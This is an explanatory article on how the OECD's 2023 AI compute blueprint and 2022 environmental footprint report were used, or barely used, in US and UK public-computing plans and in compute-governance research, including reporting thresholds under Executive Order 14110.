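# How the OECD's AI Compute Blueprint Has Been Used in Compute Policy Debates

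## What the two OECD reports proposed, 2020 to 2023

The OECD's AI compute blueprint is a non-binding policy paper on how a government can work out how much computing power for artificial intelligence its country has and how much it needs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly rich democracies, published it in February 2023 as *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. In November 2022, the OECD had published a companion paper, also non-binding, on AI's use of energy, water and materials, *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (the "footprint report").

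Both papers are relevant to later arguments about public supercomputers, regulating AI through its chips, and national control of AI, but this does not show how much those arguments drew on them. An author can cite the blueprint to support a general remark without using its definitions, questions or measures, so it helps to know first what these are.

### Compute, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a program called a model learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. One common kind of model, the neural network, contains many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the output is good enough. During inference, which follows training, the finished model uses its now-fixed weights to compute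 an answer from a new input, such as a photograph or a question.

One training run takes far more computation than one inference. But the OECD points out that inference usually takes more computation over a system's life, because developers train a model only a few times while users may run it for years. Training also generally requires large central machines, whereas some inference can run on a phone.

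The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer handles many kinds of tasks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out many calculations at the same time, which happens to suit neural networks, and engineers have since designed other chips specifically for AI, such as tensor processing units. To be useful, chips need memory, storage, a network and software, and engineers call all these layers together, including the chips, a stack.

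A computer's speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which are roughly calculations with decimals. Frontier, the American machine that was the world's fastest in November 2022, reached about 1.1 billion billion FLOPS. This rate differs from the total number of operations a job requires. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy Frontier for about ten and a half days at full speed. The OECD blurs this distinction when it gives the growth in training needs "in FLOPS". That passage draws on a 2018 OpenAI estimate that the total computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012.

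### From a task force to an expert group

The work began in October 2020 with a one-page concept note, the OECD's *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020). It argued that policy makers had paid attention to data and algorithms but had comparatively overlooked compute. The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 already recommended that governments foster digital infrastructure, and the OECD now wanted a task force to measure and compare countries' supplies of AI compute. Keith Strier, a vice president at the chip designer NVIDIA, had expressed interest in co-chairing it. The OECD planned to invite public bodies such as the US National Science Foundation, along with chip makers, cloud companies, data centre operators, consultancies, academics and OpenAI.

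Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who was about to join the task force, explained the purpose to VentureBeat in early 2021 by comparing compute to electricity and oil. Clark said it would be difficult to build national and international policy around those resources if no one measured them, and that compute is likewise a key input to AI. Karine Perset of the OECD told VentureBeat that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". Perset hoped for a single metric that economists could compare with figures such as income per head.

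The comparison with oil holds only in part, because a supercomputer for weather models and a cluster of GPUs for training language models can have the same rated speed but very different value for AI. According to VentureBeat, the task force would start with government data centres and supercomputers, go on to state-owned clouds, and exclude military systems, phones and other devices outside data centres, and the public clouds of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Strier was less categorical about the public cloud in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a process note for the group. Strier wrote that its capacity was hard to assign to a country, but that the OECD could still record which governments relied on it in their AI plans. Strier also announced a framework for measuring domestic capacity, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging whether a country's capacity was sufficient.

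In 2021 Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra made the case to a wider public in the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*. They reviewed forty national AI plans and found that, on average, 269 of a plan's 23,202 words, or 1.2%, dealt with compute. Word counts are a crude guide to a government's priorities, and the article describes the remaining 98.8% as "vision", which was hardly true of all of it. Strier and Mishra urged governments to write national AI compute plans with sections on capacity, effectiveness and resilience, the same three headings that the OECD used in 2023. Because those headings were in circulation well before the blueprint, their use in a later document is not enough to show that it drew on the OECD paper.

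The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. When the blueprint came out, the group's co-chairs were Strier, Clark (by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic) and Tamsin Heath of the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Two other British officials and Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN supercomputing centre, were earlier co-chairs. The OECD describes the participants as policy makers, operators of public computing infrastructure, industry and academics. Between April 2021 and April 2022, the group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting of the blueprint, with a contribution from Lennart Heim, a researcher who later wrote about compute governance.

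### A definition and a list of questions

The Expert Group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it defined the term as one or more "stacks of hardware and software used to support specialised AI ..." in an efficient way. The efficiency requirement separates AI compute from computing in general, since an ordinary processor can also train a neural network, but slowly and with high energy use. The definition sets no minimum size, so it covers a laptop that a student uses for data science as well as a supercomputer. "National AI compute capacity" means all the resources that can support AI development and use towards a country's policy goals. The group did not manage to define a single unit for measuring this total, which the OECD attributes to the complexity of the stacks.

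According to the OECD, a national plan should answer three questions: how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs to achieve the aims of its AI strategy, and how it compares with other countries. To answer them, the OECD divides the subject into three dimensions and lists further questions for each part of each dimension.

| Dimension | Parts | One of the questions for governments |
|---|---|---|
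| Capacity | Availability and use, now and in future | How much of the country's general-purpose computing can also serve AI? |
| Effectiveness | People, policy, innovation, access | Are there enough workers with the skills to use the equipment well? |
| Resilience | Security, sovereignty, sustainability | How much capacity lies within the country's borders and under its laws? |

Capacity is the dimension closest to a measurement. A government would first assess current supply and demand, then forecast both and keep monitoring them. The blueprint includes effectiveness because a country can buy first-rate machines and still waste them if it lacks engineers or its researchers cannot afford the access fees. Resilience covers chip supply, the strength of the electricity grid, cyberattacks, and who owns the machines.

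Several of these entries depend on what counts as domestic, which the OECD leaves open. For example, a foreign company may own a data centre in the country, or a domestic firm may rent machines abroad. The OECD suggests that a country could regard capacity as "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic laws and regulations, but lets each government decide what to include. Two governments could therefore follow the blueprint and still produce totals that aren't comparable, which would make the third question harder to answer.

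Governments can also choose between scaling up and scaling out. A scale-up policy funds a few large systems, on which researchers can train the biggest models and aim for breakthroughs in a field such as medicine. A scale-out policy funds many smaller systems so that more students, researchers and firms can use AI. The OECD cites Thailand and Indonesia, where universities run small clusters with state support, as examples of scaling out, and it raises the option of subsidising powerful laptops. It does not recommend one policy over the other, and its two sample profiles also leave the choice open. An emerging economy with few data centres might look for partnerships and a baseline of capacity, while an advanced one might ask how easily local businesses can use existing capacity.

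The blueprint mostly gives governments questions to answer. It contains no target for any country, no formula for converting an AI strategy into a required number of chips, and no threshold for sufficient capacity. One annex reviews thirteen existing datasets and indices, many of them not specific to AI. Another lists indicators still "under discussion", including the utilisation rate of computing clusters and the price of renting AI compute in the cloud. The blueprint provides a preliminary version of the first product in Strier's earlier note, the measuring framework, but not the comparison tool or the model of sufficiency. The OECD later published a narrower comparison on its *AI Compute* page, which counts the regions where cloud companies operate.

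### What the available numbers could show

The best public data at the time came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that appears twice a year. In the November 2022 edition, which the OECD analysed, China had the most machines, with 32% of the list, ahead of the United States with 25% and Japan with 6%. But the United States had 44% of the total performance, compared with 13% for Japan and 11% for China. The average American machine on the list was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

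The second ranking is better than the first, which counts a machine at the bottom of the list the same as Frontier, but it still does not measure AI capacity. The list's compilers rank computers by Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a set of linear equations, and do not separate systems equipped for AI from the rest. Adding up the results is also misleading because a single job cannot run across several supercomputers, so ten machines whose speeds add up to Frontier's could not do what Frontier does. Owners enter the list voluntarily, so neither ranking counts machines that a company or government chooses not to submit. The OECD acknowledges these limits and calls the performance figures a "preliminary and directional proxy".

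Even an exact inventory of hardware would not show how much of it is used for AI. The OECD found few estimates of that share. Google estimated that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use from 2019 to 2021, and a large cloud provider that asked for anonymity estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. Each figure comes from a single company, and both are now several years old.

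The Expert Group's survey, which ran in March and April 2022, was an attempt to ask users directly. It drew 118 responses, which the OECD calls "complete" in its main text and "partially or fully completed" in the annex. The second description must be the right one, because the number of answers varies from question to question:

- 27% of respondents measured how much AI compute they had, and another 22% did so irregularly (78 answers).
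- 52% had trouble getting enough of it (77 answers).
- 44% named cost as a main barrier, well ahead of expertise at 20% and availability at 13% (108 answers).

The 27% therefore stands for about 21 respondents, and the 52% for about 40. The survey targeted people who already knew about AI compute, and only 2% of respondents were in Africa and 2% in the United Kingdom. The result is a useful sign that even informed organisations often did not keep count, but it cannot support a statement about any one country or about companies in general.

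The OECD acknowledges other limits. There was little standardised, validated data, and a few hardware and cloud companies held much of it and in some cases regarded it as commercially sensitive. The analysis deals mainly with machine learning and leaves out the computing used to clean and prepare data. The definition of AI compute might also need refining.

One sentence in the blueprint exists in two versions. The abstract that the OECD posted on 28 February 2023 says that no country "has data on, or a targeted plan for" its AI compute capacity, while the document dated 12 June 2023 says that no country has "sufficient data". The OECD's launch page carries both wordings. The later version is easier to defend because it allows for partial efforts. The blueprint itself names some: a Canadian assessment of research computing needs from 2020, the British review of 2022, and the plans for a US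 National AI Research Resource.

### The footprint report

The blueprint treats sustainability as one part of resilience. The OECD had already covered it at length in the footprint report, with input from the same Expert Group and from experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. That report distinguishes the direct impacts of producing, transporting, operating and discarding equipment from the indirect impacts of what people do with AI.

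Researchers knew most about operation. Data centres used 200 to 250 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, about 1% of world demand, according to International Energy Agency figures that the OECD cites. That share had barely changed since 2014 because efficiency gains had offset most of the growth in workloads. The share was much higher in some countries. In Ireland, data centres used 11% of metered electricity in 2021. AI accounted for only a fraction of these totals. All of these figures are out of date, since they predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of the month the footprint report appeared.

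The OECD found no AI-specific indicators for the other stages, only figures for information technology as a whole. Production matters more than the debate suggests, because as data centres switch to renewable electricity, their operating emissions fall and constructing buildings and making chips account for a larger share of the remainder, more than 80% in some projections. At Meta, emissions from the value chain, which covers suppliers and other activities outside the company's direct control, rose from 44% of the total in 2017 to 99% in 2020. Data on water use was also incomplete, as only a third to a half of data centre operators compiled and reported it.

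The report lists measures for each stage, most of which engineers already know. One is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a data centre draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so 1.0 is ideal. A Norwegian data centre in a former mine, cooled with sea water, guarantees 1.15. The measure shows how much energy goes to cooling and other overheads, but not how much electricity the computers use in total or whether they are doing anything worthwhile.

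AI's indirect environmental impacts can be positive or negative. AI can help run an electricity grid more efficiently, but it can also help a company find oil or persuade shoppers to buy more. Efficiency savings may disappear through a rebound effect, in which a service becomes cheaper and people use more of it. The consultancy BCG estimated that AI could help cut 5 to 10% of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, but the OECD notes that the methods behind such estimates vary and that the firms often do not disclose them. The OECD gives no net figure of its own, and this evidence would not have supported a reliable one.

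The OECD ends with five recommendations:

1. Agree on common terms, indicators and standards for measuring AI's environmental impact.
2. Collect more data on countries, companies and individual AI models.
3. Separate the share of AI from that of general-purpose computing, or find a usable proxy for it.
4. Look beyond the energy use and carbon emissions of running equipment, to water, minerals, biodiversity and waste.
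5. Improve transparency and equity, because experts from advanced economies do most of the analysis while the OECD expects the harm to fall disproportionately on emerging ones.

The blueprint repeats the third recommendation almost unchanged, as one of six gaps in what governments know. Most of the data that the two papers call for would have to come from the companies that own the machines, and much of those companies' disclosure was voluntary. The OECD encourages reporting requirements for environmental data but does not draft any. The blueprint proposes only that companies, governments and statistical offices collaborate.

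## The US and UK reviews of public computing, 2023 to 2026

The United States and the United Kingdom were already planning public computing for AI while the OECD was drafting its blueprint, so the blueprint can have had little effect on their first plans. In June 2021, the US government launched a task force to design a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing service for researchers. The task force released its interim report in May 2022, alongside the White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), and its final report on 24 January 2023, according to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). The British review was under way by June 2022, when the UK government put up the web page *Future of Compute Review* (2022), and ended on 6 March 2023. An OECD committee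 approved the blueprint on 23 December 2022, but the OECD did not publish it until 28 February 2023, after the final American report and six days before the British one.

Drafts of the blueprint could have reached both governments earlier, because some of the same people were involved. Lynne Parker of the White House co-chaired the NAIRR task force until August 2022, and Manish Parashar of the National Science Foundation (NSF) co-chaired it from October 2021. The OECD thanks both for contributing to the blueprint, and British officials co-chaired its Expert Group. Lennart Heim, who helped with the blueprint, later joined Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues in signing *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which criticises the British review for saying too little about responsible use. This overlap does not prove influence, and ideas could have passed in either direction. The only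 borrowing on record is by the OECD, which cites both national exercises as examples in the blueprint.

The texts give no sign that either review drew on the OECD's work on compute. The British panel mentions the OECD once, in a footnote that defines the "digital sector", and never mentions the blueprint, the footprint report or the Expert Group. The American task force does not mention the OECD in its chapters on the resource's purpose and governance. Its definition of AI, a machine-based system that predicts, recommends or decides in pursuit of goals that people set, follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly, but the task force took it from a US law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Some OECD wording therefore probably reached the plan through Congress, but that wording did not concern compute.

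### The American plan

Congress had asked whether a shared research resource was feasible and how to build one. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) concludes that one is both feasible and advisable. The task force was concerned that much AI research needs computing power and data that only large technology companies and well-funded universities have. The NAIRR would give American researchers, teachers, students and some small firms access to both through a single website. A class that needed about $1,000 worth of computing would get a decision on its request within two weeks, while expert panels would judge larger requests every quarter. The system would include at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

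The task force feared that a single agency in full control would neglect researchers whom other agencies support, so it proposed dividing the work. A majority of its members wanted the NSF to house the programme and pay an independent organisation to run it from day to day. A committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy. Universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would supply the computing, and the agencies would pay for it.

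The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go on computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart to keep the equipment up to date. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million. The NAIRR Task Force based these figures on recent prices, estimated use and the expected growth of the research community. They are therefore a budget for one service and are of little use for estimating how much AI compute the whole country needs.

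The task force also wanted operators to measure the energy use of individual components, choose efficient suppliers and recycle old equipment. The footprint report had covered these subjects two months earlier, but the task force directed suppliers to an American programme, Energy Star for Data Centers.

It had also suggested a pilot, so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system. The NSF launched one in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, many of them technology companies that donated computing time. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law, in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2025 the NSF invited proposals for a centre to run the NAIRR long term, although Congress had still not provided the $2.6 billion.

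### The British review

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) was broader than the American plan. Its five-member panel, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, looked at weather models and engineering simulations as well as AI. Like the OECD's Expert Group, the panel found no standard definition of compute, so it used one from a 2021 report by the Government Office for Science: systems that bring together processing power, memory, storage and networks "at scale" for tasks "beyond the capabilities of everyday computers". This definition excludes a student's laptop, which the OECD's covers, and includes supercomputers that never run AI, so the two would give different totals for the same country.

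The panel made ten recommendations:

1. Publish a ten-year vision in 2023 and a roadmap by spring 2024.
2. Set up a national body to coordinate public compute.
3. Help more people and firms to use compute, especially small businesses.
4. Build an exascale computer, which performs at least a billion billion operations a second, by 2026.
5. Make it easier to move work between public machines and commercial clouds.
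6. Create an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 advanced AI chips by summer 2023.
7. Plan and buy equipment with its environmental impact in mind.
8. Train and retain skilled staff.
9. Give guidance on security.
10. Work with other countries.

The reviews' recommendations fit easily under the blueprint's headings of capacity, effectiveness and resilience, but that doesn't show that the blueprint influenced them. Almost any plan for public computing has to cover equipment, staff and security, and the Government Office for Science had already called for strategic planning and better coordination in 2021.

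The panel's best-known finding is that the UK had only 1.3% of "global compute capacity" in November 2022. That description is too broad, because the figure appears to be the UK's share of the total speed of the machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The panel uses that list for its international comparisons and elsewhere calls the same figure a share of worldwide "performance". The blueprint gives the UK 3% of the machines on the list, or 15 machines. The two percentages are compatible if the average speed of those machines was less than half the average for the list. The fastest of them, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th and was 56 times slower than Frontier. Neither percentage covers the commercial clouds that, according to the panel, almost all AI users relied on.

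The UK government's review has a more useful number for AI. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, then among NVIDIA's best AI chips, at public facilities. The Italian supercomputer Leonardo had 14,000, although it also served other fields, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. The review panel based its target of 3,000 on existing supply, investment abroad and the size of recent training projects. For comparison, French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months. The target is a reasonable judgement about what would relieve a shortage, but the panel gives no calculation to support 3,000 over 2,000 or 5,000.

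Better data would have helped the panel, since public facilities did not routinely record the requests they turned down and cloud companies did not publish usage figures. The panel therefore wanted the new national body to survey users regularly and measure supply and demand. The blueprint makes a similar recommendation, but the panel had encountered the lack of data in its own work.

### The AI Research Resource and the exascale machine

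The UK government promised £900 million for exascale and AI computing when the review came out, according to *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, by the industry association techUK. The AI part became the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI alone has more than 5,400 AI chips, well over the 3,000 the panel called for, but it was not fully running until July 2025, two years after the panel's deadline.

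The exascale machine took longer. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for the AIRR, and said its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The panel had estimated that such a machine takes about 18 months to build once the contract is signed, so its 2026 target was by then almost impossible to meet.

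In January 2025, the government committed to expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. In July 2025, it published the UK Compute Roadmap, which the panel had wanted by spring 2024.

### How much compute does the UK need?

The roadmap's evidence annex, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), is the most detailed attempt by either government to estimate how much compute its country needs. DSIT commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to forecast supply and demand up to 2035. The forecasts are in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power drawn by the computers. DSIT estimates that 1 GW can run about a million high-end GPUs, if each draws 1,000 watts and nothing else uses the power. Power is a practical unit because developers often use it to announce a data centre's capacity. But chips keep getting more efficient, so a gigawatt in 2035 will support far more computing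 than it does today.

McKinsey built up the demand forecast from several parts:

- **Business use.** It estimated how much each industry could gain from AI, how quickly firms would adopt it and what they would spend, and then converted the spending into power.
- **Consumer use.** It multiplied the number of times a day that a person would use a chatbot by the computing each use requires.
- **Training.** It took the known training costs of developers such as OpenAI and assumed that they would keep growing as before.
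- **Other computing.** It relied on figures for chip shipments.

For supply, McKinsey added announced projects to existing data centres, and then estimated what share of future spending by the five largest cloud companies would go to the UK. Most figures for the years after 2030 simply extend earlier or global trends. The results for 2035 vary widely, from a starting point of 1.8 GW for both supply and demand in 2024:

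| Scenario for 2035 | Demand (GW) | Supply (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Medium | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| High | 13.6 | 11.0 |

DSIT writes that supply could fall short "even under optimistic conditions", and the table shows a shortfall in each row. But each row pairs supply and demand scenarios of the same level, and other pairings are possible. High supply would more than cover medium demand, and three of the nine possible combinations have no gap in 2035.

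The headline figure, a gap of 5 GW by 2030, also depends on the choice of scenarios, which the executive summary does not mention. It is based on the highest demand scenario for that year, 8.5 GW, and a supply of 3.3 GW. In the combination McKinsey considers most likely, supply is the same but demand is 6.3 GW, so the gap is 3 GW. In DSIT's medium supply scenario, which assumes that new data centres no longer face long waits for a grid connection, supply reaches 5.3 GW in 2030 and the gap shrinks to 1 GW.

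A national total is also a poor guide to who can get compute. In the model, supply matches demand in 2024, yet DSIT reports that a public GPU cluster for researchers was oversubscribed by 350%. Both can be true because companies that can pay commercial prices get what they need, while academics wait for subsidised machines.

DSIT justifies the twentyfold expansion of the AIRR with a forecast that the public sector will need up to 0.2 GW by 2030, about 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. But the calculation compares future demand, most of which would come from running AI in healthcare, with the present capacity of two machines that mainly serve research. The government also announced the target six months before it published the annex containing the forecast, so the public record does not show whether the forecast led to the target or came afterwards to support it.

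DSIT calls the analysis preliminary and says that it is not an agreed government forecast. More efficient models could reduce the need for compute, or make AI so useful that demand rises, and generative AI could also spread more slowly than McKinsey expects. Outsiders cannot check much of the work, because many footnotes refer only to McKinsey's internal analysis. Some of the figures that they can check are wrong or misleading:

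- DSIT puts the cost of training GPT-4 in the UK at £9.5 billion. Almost all of this is the cost of running a 1 GW data centre for a year, although DSIT says elsewhere that the training took between 0.01 and 0.1 GW.
- It forecasts that AI in the UK will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. This is many times what the whole country uses in a year, and must be a mistake in the units.

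Neither error affects the forecasts of supply and demand, but they suggest that nobody checked the document very carefully.

### The blueprint's three questions

The two countries answered the OECD's questions to different degrees:

| Question | US task force, 2023 | UK panel, 2023 | DSIT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is there? | A description of existing research facilities | Fewer than 1,000 A100s for researchers | 1.8 GW in about 330 data centres, for all uses |
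| How much is needed? | $2.6 billion for a research service | 3,000 AI chips at once and an exascale machine by 2026 | 7.4 to 13.6 GW by 2035, for all uses |
| How does the country compare? | By research papers and patents, not compute | Tenth in Top500 performance | 3% of world data centre capacity, falling to 1.5% by 2030 |

The American task force hardly addressed the first and third questions, because Congress had asked it to design a service, not to measure the country's compute. The British panel answered all three in part. DSIT went furthest and separated AI from other computing in its forecasts, as the OECD had recommended. The blueprint was meant to make countries comparable, but readers could not compare these two from the documents, because the US stated its needs in dollars and the UK in chips and gigawatts.

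DSIT cites the blueprint, which was by then more than two years old, in support of a single sentence. That sentence says that people who work with AI compute need the right skills and training, which is a fair summary of one of the OECD's findings. DSIT does not use the OECD's definition, three dimensions or list of indicators, and it describes compute as "essentially the computer chips used to process data", which leaves out the software that the OECD includes. The government had already asked the review panel about future needs in 2022, so it did not need the OECD to suggest that question.

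DSIT does not cite the footprint report, although it estimates that AI compute will cause 34 to 123 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4% of the UK total. It also uses the OECD's terms differently, counting construction and manufacturing as indirect impacts where the OECD counts them as direct. It does not estimate the effects of AI's applications, and it leaves out mining for raw materials and the disposal of old hardware because it lacks data that the OECD asked governments in 2022 to collect.

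## Research on governing AI through computing power, 2023 to 2026

The OECD and the British review panel both asked how a country could get enough computing power for AI. In March 2023, soon after the panel published its review, five researchers asked how a government could use computing power to oversee AI. Researchers now call this approach compute governance.

Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed the plan for the AIRR, but they objected that the panel had ignored responsible use. The panel acknowledged that compute-intensive AI poses "novel risks", but only in one short paragraph, and it recommended nothing to reduce them. The response makes four proposals:

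1. Researchers who want larger amounts of the AIRR's computing power should have to show that they will use it responsibly, or let outsiders examine their systems.
2. AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold to the government, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary pilot could come first.
3. Cloud companies should check who is buying very large amounts of computing power, as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering.
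4. The AIRR should give academics access to companies' most advanced models as well as to machines.

Access to models is also relevant to the compute divide between companies and universities. An academic who wants to test a company's model for dangerous behaviour needs access to the model more than a supercomputer, so a count of public chips leaves out part of what researchers lack. But that access requires the company's permission.

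A group of AI governance experts had already made some of these points to the panel in evidence to the UK government's review. They proposed monitoring AI development in tiers according to how much compute it uses. The March 2023 response does not mention the OECD.

### The case for governing compute

Lennart Heim and three of the other signatories then joined fifteen more authors, including several from OpenAI, to make the argument at length. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip. They argue that four properties make compute the easiest input to govern:

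- It is detectable. A large AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can cut off a user, and two customers cannot use the same computing power at once.
- It is quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed and memory.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

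The last property shows how the question had moved from securing a supply of computing power to overseeing its use. In the blueprint, the OECD warns that a concentrated chip industry is more vulnerable to shocks, which is a problem for a country that wants a steady supply. But concentration helps a government that wants to know who is building the largest AI systems, because it has only a few companies to deal with.

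Sastry and colleagues also argue against relying only on rules about how people use AI. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, but a copy of the finished model can run on far fewer. If someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, a regulator has little chance of finding every copy. The original training run is much easier to find.

Control over compute could strengthen three abilities of a government. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI. Governments could require companies to report large training runs, or set up an international registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. They might also learn what kind of work a cluster is doing without reading the customer's data, since a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model usually reads data stored nearby.

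Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. Public services such as the AIRR already do this, and governments could go further by reserving cheap computing time for poorer countries or for work on defences against cyberattacks. More radical options include an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a "compute reserve", which would buy most new AI chips and release them faster or slower to control the pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using control over chips and cloud services to prevent or punish rule violations. Sastry and colleagues describe its technical forms as highly speculative.

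The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they discuss the risks at length. Monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected such information would attract spies. Licences could protect large companies from competition, and control over compute could help a government suppress dissent. To limit these risks, the authors would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing, and review any threshold at least once a year. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so narrow rules would leave almost all computing unaffected.

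Other objections concern whether compute governance would work. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so governments could anticipate new abilities and prepare before they spread. This reply is weaker for specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Changes after training can also be cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and one GPU. Compute governance therefore suits risks from a few very large general models, as Sastry and colleagues conclude, and other risks need other rules.

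### What the paper takes from the OECD

The paper cites OECD work in five places:

| OECD source | Point that the citation supports |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | AI systems go through a development phase and a deployment phase |
| Blueprint and the Expert Group's web page | States care how much compute they have |
| Expert Group's web page | Governments are trying to change how compute is distributed between countries |
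| Footprint report | People have used the visibility of supercomputers to quantify AI's climate impact |
| Footprint report | Data on compute use would help to assess AI's environmental impact |

All five are passing citations. Sastry and colleagues do not apply the OECD's definition of AI compute, its three questions for governments or its three dimensions. Their governance proposals focus on high-end chips in large data centres, a much narrower range of equipment than the OECD's definition covers. They discuss a "compute divide" but credit the idea to academic research from 2020 that the blueprint also cites.

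Two of the citations match their sources only loosely. Sastry and colleagues describe the Expert Group's mission as promoting access to compute, but the group mainly worked to define and measure compute so that governments could see gaps in access. They also cite the footprint report as an example of quantifying AI's climate impact, although the OECD's main finding was that the data needed to quantify it were missing.

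The citation on usage data comes closest to a substantive use of the Blueprint. If cloud companies had to report large training runs for safety reasons, the same reports could supply some of the environmental data the OECD had asked for. But Sastry and colleagues give the idea only a few lines and adopt none of the OECD's environmental indicators.

A likely reason for such light use is that a guide to planning national capacity is of little help to someone who wants to find and regulate the largest training runs. Heim worked on both documents, so the light use cannot be due to ignorance of the blueprint.

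### Counting chips and counting countries

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but the OECD's Expert Group could not find a single unit for a country's AI compute. In an overview note for the original task force, the OECD (2021) had earlier attributed governments' poor information partly to a lack of "widely accepted definitions, standards, and benchmarks". Both positions can be right, because a chip or a training run is much easier to measure than a whole country's AI compute.

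The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the time the chips run and the share of their rated speed that they achieve. A company that ran 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days, at 30% of their rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second, would use about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is close to the third-party estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use.

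Even this figure is approximate, because a chip's rated speed depends on how precisely it handles numbers, and usually only the operator knows how much of that speed a run achieves. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised. However, a regulator can tolerate some error if it only wants to identify the largest runs.

The same calculation does not work for a country, because many machines also do non-AI work and companies rent chips across borders. Adding up the rated speeds would not measure how much AI work the country's own researchers and companies could do.

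Sastry and colleagues meet the same problem when they consider using satellite images to estimate a state's AI capabilities. Most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so images of the buildings do not show how much AI compute is inside. The OECD had asked governments to measure AI compute separately from general-purpose compute. The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues propose would help separate the two by showing who owns advanced chips, though not who rents them or how heavily they are used. They propose it for oversight and do not connect it with the blueprint, but it would answer part of the OECD's first question, how much AI compute a country has.

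The OECD itself has made the clearest later use of the blueprint. *The geography of AI compute*, a working paper the OECD prepared with researchers from Oxford University Innovation, applies the blueprint's data collection framework by tracking where public cloud companies make AI compute available. This use is substantive, whereas the British government only cited the blueprint in passing in 2025. But the paper continues the OECD's own work on national capacity, and does not show that compute governance researchers have adopted the framework.

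### Compute thresholds after 2023

The United States adopted versions of two of the joint response's ideas within eight months. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might help someone design a biological weapon. The order also provided for checks on foreign customers who rent enough computing power for a very large training run. There is no evidence that the joint response led to these measures, and several other researchers had made similar proposals.

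When Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. They write that renting this much computing power would cost at least $100 million, so only large companies would be affected. The assumptions in their footnote give a price of about $520 million, since $100 million corresponds to a run the size of GPT-4, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The higher price strengthens their point, but only temporarily, because they also report that the compute used for notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a developer would go from GPT-4's estimated total to the threshold in about 14 months.

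The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. This rule came closest in the order to addressing the blueprint's first question, because it would have given the government a list of the country's largest AI clusters.

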